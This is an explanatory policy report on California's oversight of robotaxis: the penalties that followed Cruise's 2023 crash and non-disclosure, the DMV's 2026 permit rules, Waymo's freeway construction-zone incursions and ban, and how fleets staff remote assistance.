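| September 26, 2024 | NHTSA | One-day and ten-day reports that left out the dragging, in breach of the standing order on crash reports (49 U.S.C. § 30166) | $1.5 million, plus at least two years of extra reporting |
| November 2024 | U.S. Justice Department | Providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation | $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

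The California DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run cars without a safety driver, though many accounts say it "revoked" the permit, including Newsday, Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* and the California State Assembly paper. According to the DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the company could apply to have the permit back once it had met the department's conditions. Cruise also kept its permit to test with a safety driver. The distinction made little practical difference, because Cruise never regained permission to operate without a safety driver.

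The utilities commission objected to a blog post in which Vogt wrote that Cruise had "proactively shared information" with regulators. The commission said the company had withheld information from it for 15 days. In January 2024, Cruise offered to pay $75,000. Transport Topics reports a final figure of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* covered only Cruise's crash reports and expressly left open the agency's separate investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. Cruise had to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety measures, and GM's representatives had to attend quarterly meetings with the agency. NHTSA treated Cruise as both the maker of the driving system and the operator of the cars, so it did not have to decide whether the maker or the operator was responsible for reporting honestly.

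Under the deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors filed the criminal charge but agreed not to pursue it if Cruise kept to the terms for three years. Cruise had to pay the fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. Smart Cities Dive reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, had also opened an investigation by January 2024.

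### The fines and the permit

The three payments total about $2.1 million. Bloomberg News reported at the time of the suspension that Cruise had spent $1.4 billion in cash, so the payments were less than 0.2% of that amount.

Losing the permit did Cruise far more damage, because it could no longer carry passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco, its home market. Within days it paused driverless service everywhere else too. In November it recalled all 950 of its driving systems to install software that would have kept the car still after the crash. In December it cut 24% of its workforce, and much of the senior leadership left. GM announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, although the California State Assembly paper dates this to October. Confirmation that the passenger service would not return came in February 2025. GM kept the technology for the driver-assistance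 system in its own cars.

The suspension was one reason for the closure. Cruise was also losing money heavily before the crash, and its parent company may have grown unwilling to keep funding it regardless of the suspension. But the suspension kept Cruise from running robotaxis for over a year, which left it no way to earn that money back. By suspending Cruise, the DMV did the company more damage than the three authorities that fined it, although the DMV itself imposed no fine.

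### Whether Cruise was punished for the crash or for the disclosure

Authorities fined Cruise only for what it said or left out about the crash. They did not fine it for running the woman over, which was probably unavoidable, or for the avoidable dragging that followed.

The DMV's first ground for suspending Cruise's permits was that the car's second movement had put the pedestrian at risk of further injury, and that the rest of the fleet might do the same. Its second was that Cruise had failed to disclose that movement. The DMV wanted both problems fixed before it would return the permits, so Cruise had to explain the technical cause of the crash and why it had not shared complete footage at first.

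Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", and the timing partly supports that view. The DMV had the full video on October 13 but let the cars run for another 11 days. In that time, its officials accused Cruise of misleading them, and a Highway Patrol official told the company that they felt "punked". The DMV had taken away Pony.ai's permit after its 2021 crash, though, so it was willing to act on bad driving alone. If Cruise had been open from the start, it would probably still have faced some restriction, because its cars had a dangerous defect. But the DMV had settled for a voluntary fleet cut in August and might well have accepted another while Cruise fixed the software.

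An operator that expects to lose its permit whether or not it is honest may be tempted to keep quiet about bad news. Candour benefits an operator only if the regulator treats open companies noticeably better than secretive ones, which was difficult when the DMV had few options between a warning and a suspension. The intermediate powers it gained in 2026 should help, since it can now restrict a company that admits a fault and save suspension for one that hides it.

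The chance of being caught matters at least as much as the penalty. The DMV found out from another agency, which Bloomberg News identified as NHTSA, and NHTSA knew because Cruise had sent it the video. If Cruise had kept the recording from everyone, officials might have had only rumours and a few bystanders' clips. Large fines would do little to fix that. Requiring companies to hand over the raw footage within hours would do more, because the regulator would no longer depend on the company to point out the worst part.

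In 2023, the DMV required crash reports only for cars operating under a testing permit. Cruise's car was operating under a commercial permit, so the company did not have to report the crash. The DMV punished Cruise for misleading it in a briefing the company had volunteered to give. A company that gave no briefing could not have been punished on that ground. Since April 2026, operators have had to send the DMV their crash data whichever permit they hold.

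## California's permit rules and the 2026 freeway ban on Waymo

On April 28, 2026, the California DMV adopted rules that gave it the intermediate powers it had lacked when it dealt with Cruise. On November 11, the department ordered Waymo's driverless cars off every freeway in the state but let them keep running on ordinary streets.

### Permits from two agencies

A company needs permission from two agencies to sell driverless rides in California. The DMV decides whether the company's cars may drive on public roads, and the utilities commission decides whether the company may charge passengers.

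The DMV issues three kinds of permit. Two allow testing, one with a safety driver and the other with nobody at the wheel. The third, a deployment permit, lets the public use the cars, including as paying passengers. By June 2026, 36 companies could test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six had received permits to test without one, according to the California State Assembly paper. Waymo was the only robotaxi company with a deployment permit.

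The California Public Utilities Commission licenses robotaxi companies as charter-party carriers, which are businesses that transport passengers for hire. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a letter approving an expansion of Waymo's service, lists the conditions for running without drivers. A carrier must hold a DMV deployment permit, insure its cars and write a passenger safety plan. The plan must cover, for example, how passengers will find the right car, how they can reach a person during the ride, and what the company will do if someone hostile approaches. The commission itself approved Waymo's first application in August 2023. Its staff can approve later changes if they only need to check that the plan complies with the commission's existing orders.

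Cities and counties have no veto, but the company has to tell them in writing which roads its cars will use, on what days and at what times, and when service will start.

### What a company must show before deployment

A company must now complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy self-driving cars, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Self-driving heavy trucks, which the state previously banned from its roads, need 500,000 miles in each phase. The full rules, the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, also require another 25,000 miles of testing before a company extends a car service to a new area or type of road.

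These thresholds are low for an established company. Permit holders logged more than nine million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, according to the California State Assembly paper. The thresholds can stop a newcomer from skipping a phase, but serious crashes are too rare for 50,000 miles of testing to show how often a car will have one.

The company must also describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The description has to cover five subjects:

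- functional safety, which concerns what happens when a part fails
- safety of the intended function, which concerns situations the system handles badly even though nothing has broken
- artificial intelligence safety, which concerns risks peculiar to machine learning
- cybersecurity
- operational safety, which concerns how the company runs the cars

The California DMV asks applicants to describe how their evidence supports the safety argument, but does not require them to submit all of it. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence can be highly technical and very long, and that no single safety standard exists for automated driving. According to the law blog Inside Global Tech, commenters complained that the requirement was broader than the industry's own definitions of a safety case, but the department rejected the objection. The DMV can bring in outside experts to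 review the argument, and it approves the application if it is satisfied that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The rules do not define that risk with a number.

Companies must also identify the common conditions in which their cars cannot drive reliably and explain how the cars will react to them. The department's examples include construction zones, snow, fog and black ice.

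The company must prove that it could pay a court judgment for injury, death or property damage caused by its vehicles. It can do so with an insurance policy, a bond or evidence that it has enough money itself. This requirement is in addition to the coverage that any vehicle owner in California must carry. Each car must also record at least the last 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the recording for three years.

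Since July 1, 2026, emergency officials such as fire chiefs have been able to send robotaxi companies an electronic message that marks off an area, such as the streets around a burning building. Each company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The deadline applies to the company's instruction, so a car stuck in traffic might still be inside the area after two minutes. The DMV can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars break the order. The power is meant for emergencies, so it would not normally apply to scheduled roadworks.

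### The notice of noncompliance

A traffic ticket normally goes to the driver, so California police had nobody to cite when a driverless car broke a rule. Since July 1, 2026, they have been able to issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to the company.

An officer who sees an apparent violation can stop the car and issue a notice, a form that records the rule the car seems to have broken, the date, time and place, the licence plate, and confirmation that the car was driving itself. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers or hands it to a company employee who comes to the scene. The company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer thought the driving was dangerous and marked the notice for priority review. An officer who issues a notice without stopping the car must send copies to the company and the DMV within 72 hours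 of the incident.

| | Ticket for a human driver | Notice of noncompliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for it | The driver | The company that holds the permit |
| Immediate cost | A fine | None |
| Repeated violations | Suspension of the driver's licence after a certain number | Possible restriction or suspension of the company's permit, with no set number |
| Further evidence | Usually the officer's account | Video and sensor data, if the DMV asks for them |

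After a traffic stop, the company must send the notice to the DMV. Police do not have to send a copy, and the California State Assembly paper points out that they have no clear way to check whether the DMV received the notice. A company that withheld one would be breaking the rules and could lose its permit if someone found out. This is a strange arrangement to adopt after the Cruise case, in which the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. Having officers send every notice directly to the DMV would fix this problem.

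Robotaxi companies pay parking fines and can be ticketed for stopping in a bus lane, but they face no automatic fine when a car runs a red light. According to *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026), San Francisco issued Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, and Waymo paid $957,008 for them. That is about $115 per ticket.

The lack of a fine may be a minor weakness, because even several hundred dollars per violation would be trivial for a subsidiary of Alphabet. The notices are more useful as evidence, because the DMV can demand the sensor data behind each one and look for a pattern across the fleet. The greater weakness is that the rules do not specify how many notices, or which kinds, should lead to action. Unlike a human driver with several tickets, a robotaxi company therefore cannot work out how close it is to losing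 its permit.

The DMV does not appear to have published a count of the notices issued, so it is hard to tell how often police use them.

### Restrictions short of a suspension

The DMV can now make a company run fewer cars, stop using certain areas or types of road, or run only at certain hours or in certain weather. It can also require a test driver or other employee to be in the car. It must normally give 30 days' written notice, but it can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard".

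A company that receives an immediate order has five days to ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing that it has dealt with the problem. Once satisfied, the department must lift the restriction.

### The new reports

Until 2026, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report disengagements, meaning each time the self-driving mode switched off because of a failure or because a person needed to take over. In its statement of reasons, the California DMV says these reports gave little insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine interventions. A company whose safety drivers took over at the first sign of trouble could look worse than one whose drivers waited.

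Four other reports replaced them.

| Report | What a company reports | Which cars it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilizations | Stops in an active traffic lane that end only when a person drives or retrieves the car | Driverless cars, in testing or deployment |
| System failures | Malfunctions that make a person in the driver's seat take over | Cars that have someone in that seat |
| Hard braking | Braking above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second that cuts speed by at least 3 metres per second, on roads with limits of 35 miles an hour or more | Cars in testing |
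| Miles | Distance driven in self-driving mode | All cars |

An immobilization report includes how many minutes the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks. The DMV had previously learned of such stops only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly paper.

But if a deployed robotaxi drives between traffic cones into a closed lane and leaves without hitting anything, the company does not have to file a crash report and may not have to file any of the four reports either. The DMV can demand information about such incidents, including a list of every similar one, but it must first learn of the problem, perhaps from the police, a passenger, a road crew or the news. Companies must also send the DMV a copy of any federal defect report on the day they file it, but by then they have usually been studying the problem for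 some time.

### The construction-zone failures of spring 2026

In the Phoenix area, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19, according to The Washington Times (2026). On May 18, seven of its cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area. One passenger recalled that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

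Waymo suspended all freeway driving the next day, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones*. The DMV later referred to "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the May incidents, but it is unclear from that wording whether the DMV had ordered any of them or Waymo had acted on its own.

On June 8, Waymo decided to recall the fifth-generation driving system in 3,871 cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two possible faults. The software could fail to recognise a construction zone, or it could give so much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards that the car might enter a closed lane. Neither fault involves a broken part, so both belong under "safety of the intended function" in California's safety case.

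This kind of recall can be done without bringing cars to a garage. Waymo owned every affected car and began sending out a software update on June 16, according to the recall listing *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The update was meant to make the cars detect construction zones and stay out of them. Waymo later returned to the freeways.

### The expansion approved in August

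On August 14, the utilities commission's staff let Waymo carry passengers across much more of California and use a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo had been limited to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in Northern California, and mainly to the city of Los Angeles in Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

San Diego's public transport agency objected because it feared that stopped Waymo cars would block its buses and trolleys, as they had blocked streets during a power cut in San Francisco. It also feared that robotaxis would hurt the taxi trade, and it wanted cities to have a say. The California Public Utilities Commission's staff replied that road safety was the DMV's responsibility, and that questions about taxis and local control belonged in a separate policy proceeding. Their task was only to decide whether Waymo's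 passenger safety plan met the commission's requirements.

The DMV had approved the larger area on November 21, 2025, almost five months before the first of the incidents that led to the recall. Waymo sent the commission its last supporting document on May 15, three days before seven of its cars drove through the cones in the Bay Area. Dividing the work between the agencies keeps them from repeating the same engineering review, but it also lets the commission approve an expansion based on a DMV decision made before a serious defect was discovered. The DMV can reopen its decision at any time, but the commission's process does not require the DMV to do so.

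### The November incidents and the freeway ban

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6 and three more times on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None of these incidents caused a collision or an injury.

The DMV emphasised an incident in which three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the incident to November 5, but the recall filing described by Rivers points to November 9.

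On November 10, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic (a "traffic break") on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before the officers blocked it, and a video of the attempt spread online.

The DMV's order took effect the next day. It applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo therefore still seems free to test on freeways with a safety driver, which would be a sensible way to find out whether a fix works.

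The DMV announced the order on November 17 and did not impose a fine. It said Waymo's driverless freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into active construction zones, as quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The new rules let the DMV restrict a permit without the usual 30 days' notice when there is an "imminent hazard". The DMV stressed that the incidents had recurred despite the earlier corrections.

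Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything. It said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway trips, and it did not publicly dispute the order. It also halted freeway driving in its other markets to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Its cars had been using freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California's order therefore affected three other states where the DMV has no authority. Because all the cars run closely related software, Waymo would have struggled to explain why a fault that made them too dangerous for Interstate 280 was acceptable on freeways in Texas.

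Before the DMV lifts the ban, Waymo must give it enough evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The published terms do not include a deadline, a number of test miles or a pass mark.

Waymo announced two more recalls on November 20, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One is for cars failing to stay stopped when a police officer directs traffic by hand. Waymo fixed that fault with a software update before it filed the recall. The other is for cars entering closed freeway lanes. The only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways, and Rivers reported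 on November 30 that Waymo was still working on a permanent one.

The recalls could expose Waymo to a harsher order, because the California DMV's rules let it immediately suspend any car whose driving system is under an open federal recall. Using that power here would take Waymo's whole fleet off city streets because of a freeway fault and give every company a reason to delay its next recall.

### A good average and a repeated failure

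Waymo's overall crash record looks much better than its record with closed lanes. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers notes. Around 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so even a much smaller improvement would be valuable if it held across the country.

A fair comparison of robotaxi and human crash rates has to cover similar roads and conditions and count the same kinds of crash. Robotaxi companies choose where and when their cars run, and people also drive in places and weather that those companies avoid. Crash counts are hard to match because companies must report even minor robotaxi crashes, while human drivers often don't report theirs. An average drawn mostly from city streets would also be a poor guide to safety on freeways, where cars travel faster and Waymo has less experience.

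None of the 11 closed-lane incidents that Waymo listed in November would have affected its crash rate, because the cars hit nothing. The rate could stay low while such incidents continued, until a car hit a road crew.

In Waymo's favour, 11 incidents is a small number for a company that gives more than a million rides a month in California alone. Human drivers also enter closed lanes by mistake, and nobody proposes banning them all from freeways. A ban also creates safety risks. Some passengers will switch to human drivers, and if Waymo's average safety record holds on freeways, those trips will be more dangerous. Others will stay in a Waymo but take a longer route through city streets, with more junctions and pedestrians.

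But 11 incidents caused by one piece of software are different from 11 mistakes by 11 people. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver may well read it correctly. Waymo's cars run similar software and are likely to misread it in the same way, which may be why seven of them drove through cones on one day in May and three entered the Burlingame closure. If the ADS counts as one driver, it broke the same rule 11 times in under six weeks, and a person who did that would probably lose their licence. However, the ADS also drives far more than any person. According to the California State Assembly paper, Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, a distance that would take a human dozens of lifetimes.

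The most helpful figure would be the number of closures that Waymo's cars handled correctly. Eleven failures in 200 encounters would be alarming, but 11 in 50,000 might compare well with human drivers. Waymo does not appear to have published that figure, and the state's new mileage reports will not include it, because companies report total miles and do not have to separate freeways from other roads.

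Even without that number, the DMV had good reasons to act. Waymo had diagnosed the fault in June, recalled the cars and sent out a fix, but the cars kept entering closed lanes. This suggests that its engineers had not fully understood the problem, which makes any promise that the next fix will work less credible. The danger also fell mainly on road workers, who benefit little from safer taxis and can't do much to avoid a car travelling at freeway speed.

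The ban was also narrow, so the DMV could keep Waymo off freeways until it fixed its repeated failures there, without disregarding its good average safety record. Under the old rules, the DMV would have had to either suspend Waymo, which would have removed its cars from the city streets where most of the evidence for their safety probably comes from, or do nothing, which would have left road crews at risk. Instead of a ban, the department could have allowed freeway trips with an employee in the driver's seat. That might have prevented further incursions, though the Tempe crash showed how badly people watch a machine that seldom fails.

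The case for the ban will weaken with time unless the DMV sets a clear standard for lifting it. The DMV's request for evidence that cars can handle "other roadway situations" could mean almost anything. If it published a test, such as handling a set number of real and staged lane closures with no incursions, Waymo would know what it has to achieve and the public could judge whether the DMV was too strict or too lenient.

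### An operator's duties under a manufacturer's name

The California DMV's rules place nearly all of these duties on the "manufacturer", a term the agency kept to match the state's vehicle code. Some of these duties suit the maker of an ADS, such as certifying that the software obeys traffic law, protecting it from hackers and keeping it up to date.

Many other permit rules concern the daily running of a fleet. They require someone to direct cars away from a fire within two minutes, pass on notices from the police, report cars stuck in traffic and supply trained remote staff. Restrictions on fleet size, area and hours also limit how a company runs its service. When the DMV banned Waymo from freeways, Waymo complied by changing where it sent its cars, long before it had new software to offer.

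The DMV calls Waymo a manufacturer, and the utilities commission calls it a carrier. The wording causes little trouble while Waymo develops the automated driving system, owns the cars, runs the service and holds both agencies' permits, because an order to the manufacturer or the carrier reaches the same managers.

California's permit rules could cause trouble when a company runs cars on another company's software. The DMV defines an "end user" as a person who owns or leases an autonomous vehicle and is not the manufacturer of its automated driving system. Under that definition, a company with a thousand robotaxis running on another company's software would be an end user, just like a family with one car. The software's manufacturer would have to answer for notices and immobilizations in a fleet that another company dispatched. It would also have some power over that fleet, because the rules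 forbid it to let another owner's cars drive themselves until they have the latest updates.

The commission's rules also require a carrier to hold a DMV deployment permit to offer driverless rides for money, and the DMV issues that permit only to manufacturers. Read literally, this would keep a company that only runs a fleet from getting a permit on its own. California could hold the manufacturer responsible for everything and let it recover its costs from the operator by contract, which would give an injured person or the regulator one company to pursue. But the manufacturer might not control how many cars were on the road, who was watching them or whether they went out on a given night. A separate permit for fleet operators would make the company that can control those things responsible for them, and the manufacturer would remain responsible for the software.

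## Remote assistance: how many people stand behind a fleet

When a robotaxi's software can't resolve a situation, it sends a question to a remote assistant, who looks at the scene on a screen and answers. If a fleet has too few assistants, its waiting cars can block a city's streets even if none of them has hit anything.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how their remote staff worked. His office published the replies in one file. The first is Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from Aurora, a developer of self-driving lorries.

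### From the car's question to the answer

Motional, a robotaxi developer, gives the clearest account of a single request for remote assistance in its reply. One of its cars might encounter unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area.

1. The software registers that the situation is ambiguous and brings the car to a safe stop.
2. It sends a request to Motional's centre in Las Vegas, with details of the scene and a proposed plan.
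3. An employee looks at the view from the car's outside cameras and sensors, then approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blockage.
4. The software checks the surroundings again and carries out the suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so.
5. If that does not solve the problem, the car stays stopped, and Motional may send someone to it.

Requests for help from Waymo's cars go to a shared pool of staff, and the next available person with the right certification takes each one. Some staff only check whether a car is clean or empty, while others suggest a path around an obstacle. They answer within seconds on average. The software keeps working on the problem in the meantime, and Waymo told Markey that the software usually solves it before a person replies.

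California DMV's *Express Terms*, a draft of the 2026 rules, counts real-time steering, braking, acceleration or gear changes as remote driving. Telling a car to come to a safe stop counts as assistance. The department took its definitions of both roles from SAE's standard after companies complained that its first versions did not match industry practice.

Delay matters much more to a remote driver than to a remote assistant. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about 13 feet in 300 milliseconds, so a remote driver whose video lags by that much will brake about 13 feet late. A remote assistant can work with the same lag because the car's own software does the braking.

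Tesla and Waymo both have staff who can move a car remotely, which is close to the line between assistance and driving. Tesla's staff can take over a car that is stopped or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, as a last resort. This is remote driving under California's definition, although Tesla calls these staff remote assistance operators. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained employee move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, at fixed steering angles. Waymo does not consider this remote driving and said in February that it had used the tool only in training.

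### Who decides, and who answers for a wrong answer

All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the investigation. Waymo gave the example of a car that held back from a route a person had suggested because a cyclist was about to cross it.

The software can reject advice that conflicts with what its sensors detect, but it has much less protection against a wrong answer to a question its sensors could not resolve, as a case in Austin, Texas, shows.

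Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses that school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", the NTSB found, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, including several driven by people.

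Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances. It does, although the software had little basis for rejecting the answer, since it requested help with a question it could not resolve. The car had been right to stop, and requesting help made its driving worse. Waymo could have the software require a second person to confirm every "no", or keep the car stopped until the bus moves off, because a wrong "no" could kill a child and a wrong "yes" delays the passenger by a minute.

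If the car had hit a child, the family could have argued that the remote employee was careless, and Waymo would probably have been vicariously liable for that carelessness. The family could also have blamed Waymo for a design that let one quick answer from the employee send the car past a school bus.

That would be less certain if the assistant worked for another company. Waymo supervises its staff in the Philippines partly through vendors, and a company is usually more likely to be vicariously liable for its own employees than for a contractor's. The family might then have to show that Waymo itself chose, trained or supervised the contractor badly.

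A fleet operator could also employ the assistants while another company supplied the software. If an assistant gave a wrong answer, the software company could blame the operator's employee, and the operator could reply that the software could have rejected the advice. The industry's assurance that the ADS always makes the final decision therefore tends to place legal responsibility on whoever makes the ADS. Waymo can easily accept this while it is both the maker and the operator.

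A remote assistant fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone better than Vasquez did in Tempe, because Vasquez had the whole trip to watch the road, while an assistant gets a few seconds with a scene they have not been following. Waymo measures its assistants partly on how quickly they handle requests, and it withdraws their certification immediately after a mistake until they complete more training. That may be sensible quality control, but it would be unfair to blame the assistant alone for a wrong answer if the company had designed the question badly or rushed the reply.

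Remote staff can also prevent harm after a crash. When a Waymo hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, the car stopped in its lane almost at once. An employee in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. In the 2023 Cruise crash, the car pulled over before any remote employee intervened, dragging the pedestrian underneath it. Waymo told Markey that its system will pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a person confirms it. A Waymo could therefore also drag someone if the software failed to detect them under the car.

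### What the companies disclosed

In November 2023, a month after Cruise's crash, Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, wrote in an online forum that staff were assisting the cars 2% to 4% of the time. The company told CNBC that month that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. At 4%, 20 cars would keep one assistant busy for 48 minutes of every hour.

In 2026, Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to tell Senator Markey how many remote assistance staff it had on duty. It had about 70 people working at any time and more than 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars. Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the same figures. The actual ratio changes through the day because not every car is on the road at once.

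| Company | Staff on duty | Where they work | Licence required | One-way delay | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 70 | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Yes, but a Philippine licence for staff there | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Tesla | Not given | Austin and Palo Alto | US, held for three years | Not given | Up to 10 mph |
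| Zoox | Not given | United States | Yes | 333 milliseconds at worst | No |
| Nuro | Not given | United States | US | 200 milliseconds | No |
| Motional | Not given | Las Vegas | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back to it | No |
| May Mobility | "Relatively small number" | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | No |
| Aurora (lorries) | Not given | Texas and Pittsburgh | US | Not given | No |

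About half of Waymo's remote staff work in two cities in the Philippines. They must hold a Philippine driving licence, speak good English and have a clean driving record, and Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places its cars serve. A US team handles all crashes and contact with the police, and only its members can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

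Working conditions vary by company. Aurora's remote assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes at the screen. Tesla's spend about seven and a half hours a shift in their seats. In 2025 Waymo had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit its remote assistance programme. The auditors visited a site for several days and found that Waymo followed an industry guide to good practice and that its staff were assisting the cars, not driving them.

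### What they withheld

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars need remote help. Markey's office considers this the most important omission, because a car that needs advice every few minutes is less autonomous than its maker's advertising suggests.

Waymo replied that the raw number of requests would mean little, since its software resolves most of them before anyone answers. The count could indeed mislead in the same way as the disengagement reports that California dropped. A company might also set its software to request help less often to improve its figures.

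That is a reason to publish different figures rather than none. A company could disclose how many answers its cars acted on, how long cars waited at the busiest times and how many answers later proved wrong. Waymo already scores its assistants on correctness, so it must have at least some of this data. Motional did release one useful trend, the share of its remote sessions that involved unusual stationary obstacles. That share fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% by 2026 because the software had become better at getting around them.

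Markey also asked for every crash or near miss in which remote help played a part. Motional said it had none. Waymo withheld the information as confidential on February 17, five weeks after the wrong answer in Austin. Tesla cited trade secrets and did not answer that question or the ones on frequency, delay and internal policies. Zoox pointed to its federal crash reports, and it does not ask the government to keep the descriptions in them secret. Those reports would not normally include a case like the one in Austin, where a car broke the law but hit nothing.

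### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly paper. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

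Waymo explained a few days later that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had passed through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. With lights out across the city, these requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

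Waymo then updated the software so that its cars receive information about power cuts and can cross dark junctions more decisively. This was a better fix than hiring hundreds of people to confirm that traffic lights were out. It reduces the number of questions and probably has little effect on safety if the cars were already handling most dark lights correctly. But the fix covers only power cuts. An earthquake, a flood or a faulty map could also make hundreds of cars ask for help at once, and Waymo would have to anticipate each of these separately.

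Most of the stops might not appear in California's new immobilization reports, because a car that waits ten minutes for an answer and then drives away has ended the stop by itself.

### How many people a fleet needs

A simple formula gives the number of people that a fleet keeps busy:

**Staff busy = cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60**

The companies keep the request rates secret, so the rates below are assumptions chosen to show how the formula works. They are not estimates of what happened in San Francisco.

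| | Ordinary hour | Blackout hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Requests per car per hour (assumed) | 1 | 12 |
| Minutes per request (assumed) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Staff busy | 25 | 200 |

A staff of 70 looks generous in an ordinary hour. If cars need help independently of one another, the number of people busy at any moment will average 25, with a standard deviation of about 5 (the square root of 25), so all 70 would almost never be busy at once.

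In the blackout hour, 1,000 cars send 12,000 requests. Seventy people can answer 60 each, or 4,200 in total, which leaves 7,800 unanswered.

The real queue would be shorter, because a car waiting for an answer at one junction can't reach the next one to ask again. Even so, 70 people each answering one request a minute could serve each of 1,000 cars only about once every 14 minutes. On these assumptions, a car would stand still for eight or nine of those minutes, quite possibly in a junction.

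The service breaks down in the blackout hour even though there is one person for every 14 cars, compared with one for every 43 in the ordinary hour. A regulator can learn little about this kind of failure from an average ratio, because the failure depends on how many cars need help at once. The formula also assumes that all 70 people can take any request from any city, but Waymo's assistants can answer only the kinds of question they are certified for. And because the staff serve several cities from one pool, a blackout in San Francisco could leave a car waiting in Phoenix.

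Zoox said in its reply to Markey that it tracks how busy its assistants are and, if they are close to their limit, calls in more people, shifts work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Making fewer robotaxis available works even when every assistant is busy, provided the company does it before the cars get stuck.

### California's rules for remote staff

California's 2026 rules require companies to tell the DMV who their remote assistants are and to train and certify them. Assistants must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop, keep it there and follow instructions from emergency crews. A company that uses remote drivers must also explain when they will drive and how it assigns them.

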